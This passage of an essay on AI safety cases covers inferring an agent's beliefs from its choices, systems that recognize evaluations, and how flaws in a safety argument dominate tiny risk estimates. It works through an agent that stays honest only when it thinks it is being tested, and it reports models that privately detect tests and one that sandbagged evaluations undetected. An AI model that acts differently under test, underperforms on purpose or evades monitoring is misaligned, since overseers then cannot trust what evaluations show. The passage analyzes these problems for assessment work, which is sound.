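The method is to offer the agent two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. For example, it could try to make an event happen at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. A competent agent pursues the goal that is more likely to succeed, so the value of k at which it switches goals gives a rough estimate of the event's probability, P. If P is 0.6, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07.

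Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell as the agent learned to achieve longer goals, even though the agent always failed at some of them. They also proved that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

The method is much less useful for rare disasters. If P is 1 in 10,000, the same n and δ allow an error of about 0.0015, or 15 times the true probability. Lowering that limit to P would require an agent that could achieve goals of more than 22,000 steps. A system can therefore be very capable without its behavior revealing whether it accounts for rare dangers.

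The theorem also indicates how a false belief could reduce an agent's abilities. Suppose the real probability of some event is 0.1, but it is 0.6 in the model recovered from the agent's choices. The formula implies that, for some goal of ten steps or fewer, the agent's chance of success is at most about 8 percent of the best possible chance. A designer therefore cannot impose such a large error and still expect competence at every goal, though the agent may still perform well at most tasks.

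The main limitation for a safety case is that the theorem concerns the real transition probabilities, not the agent's beliefs about them. To recover the beliefs, including false ones, Richens and colleagues assume instead that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model. An agent can violate this assumption by deliberately underperforming or by pursuing a goal other than the one the assessor gave it.

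Even a perfect method of this kind would recover only the model the agent uses now. The model class also includes everything the agent could come to believe after other experiences. An assessor could show the agent new evidence and see whether its choices change, but a belief that hasn't changed after 100 observations may still change after 1,000. Inspecting the agent's design could provide stronger evidence. For example, an engineer may be able to verify that a module can never report a risk below 0.9, though the assessor would still need to know how the planner uses that report.

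### When the system recognizes a test

Assessors can create new conditions in a test, but this helps only if the system behaves in the test as it would in real use. Suppose an agent puts the risk of detection at 0.95 in tests and 0.1 in real use. With the usual payoffs, it values deception at −90 in a test and 80 in real use, so it is honest when it is sure it is in a test. If it is unsure, it stays honest as long as it puts the chance of being in a test above about 41 percent. Both of its risk estimates may be correct, so even a proof that its model class contains the truth would not ensure that it behaves the same way in tests and in real use.

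To calculate how much this weakens the evidence, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system is deceptive. Suppose also that a deceptive system would misbehave in 20 percent of the tests it mistakes for real use and in none that it recognizes as tests, while an honest system would never misbehave. The table shows the assessor's estimate of the chance of deception after 30 tests without misbehavior.

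| Share of tests a deceptive system would recognize | Remaining probability that the system is deceptive |
|---|---|
| None | 0.014 percent |
| 90 percent | 5.7 percent |
| All | 10 percent |

The middle row assumes the system recognizes each test independently. If the tests are variations on one scenario, it may recognize all of them or none, and 30 tests may provide little more evidence than one. Anthropic faced this problem in October 2025 with Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the system card, quoted in Willison (2025), the company did not report full results from one set of tests because the model often said it recognized them. The set consisted of many similar versions of three scenarios.

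Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model says it is in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behavior. An honest system can also recognize a test, so recognition weakens a clean result only to the extent that it might change the system's behavior.

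OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for also acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what a test is supposed to show. In an update to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warned that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. According to Transformer, the evaluation organization Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model recognized tests more often.

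A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it recognizes a test, and OpenAI warns in a post on metagaming that such reasoning may not remain visible. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in 6.5 percent of turns the model's internal activity suggested that it recognized a test but its output did not mention this. Its output mentioned a test in only 1.1 percent of turns. Anthropic also found signs that the model privately suspected a test in about 29 percent of transcripts. It judged this rate low enough that, together with other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual cases.

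Monitoring a system in real use avoids artificial tests, and OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. But OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Suppose an assessor puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, that figure is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

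P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a probability of 1 in 1,000 if it were. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

This total is about one in a million, or a thousand times the assessor's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument, so lowering the original estimate to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. To reduce the total, the assessor would have to make the argument more reliable or show that a catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument fails.

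A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model and in the calculations. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, for example, the designers allowed for uncertainty and predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield of 15 megatons fell outside that range because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

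Another example is the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. A key analysis put the risk that the collider would produce matter capable of destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a serious flaw that the experts had missed. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be here to make the observation if the Earth had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was less than one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion still held. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts that review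 dangerous experiments. It concludes that the limit on the risk from the Large Hadron Collider depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment is flawed.

In a safety case based on an agent's beliefs, P(X | A), the probability of harm if the proof's assumptions hold, may be zero. All the remaining risk then comes from the chance that an assumption is false. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure that the model class is as described. If it is, the assessor is 95 percent sure that the payoffs will stay in the assumed range, and if they do, 95 percent sure that the system acts on its beliefs. The chance that all three assumptions hold is about 86 percent. If the chance of harm is 1 percent when any of them fails, the total risk is about 1 in 700.

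These numbers are only illustrative, and the probability of harm when an argument fails is especially hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher, which is their answer to the objection that a flaw could just as well mean the real risk is lower. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that people should take safety reports at face value, the combined estimate in the example would be about one in ten million, still a hundred times the original figure.

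AI developers sometimes revise their conclusions for this kind of reason. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said it made the change because it was less certain after disclosures of incidents involving models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

Ord and colleagues recommend combining independent arguments, so that one can still hold if another fails. They praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. Its first argument is that any black holes the collider produced would quickly decay. Its second is that, if the first is wrong, dangerous black holes would also have formed naturally and destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. An AI developer could similarly combine limits on belief with a capped utility function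 and monitoring.

The benefit of combining arguments depends on how independent they are. Two independent arguments that each have a 10 percent chance of failing will both fail only 1 percent of the time. But if both rely on tests, and there is a 5 percent chance that the system recognizes those tests and hides what it would otherwise do, both will fail at least 5 percent of the time.
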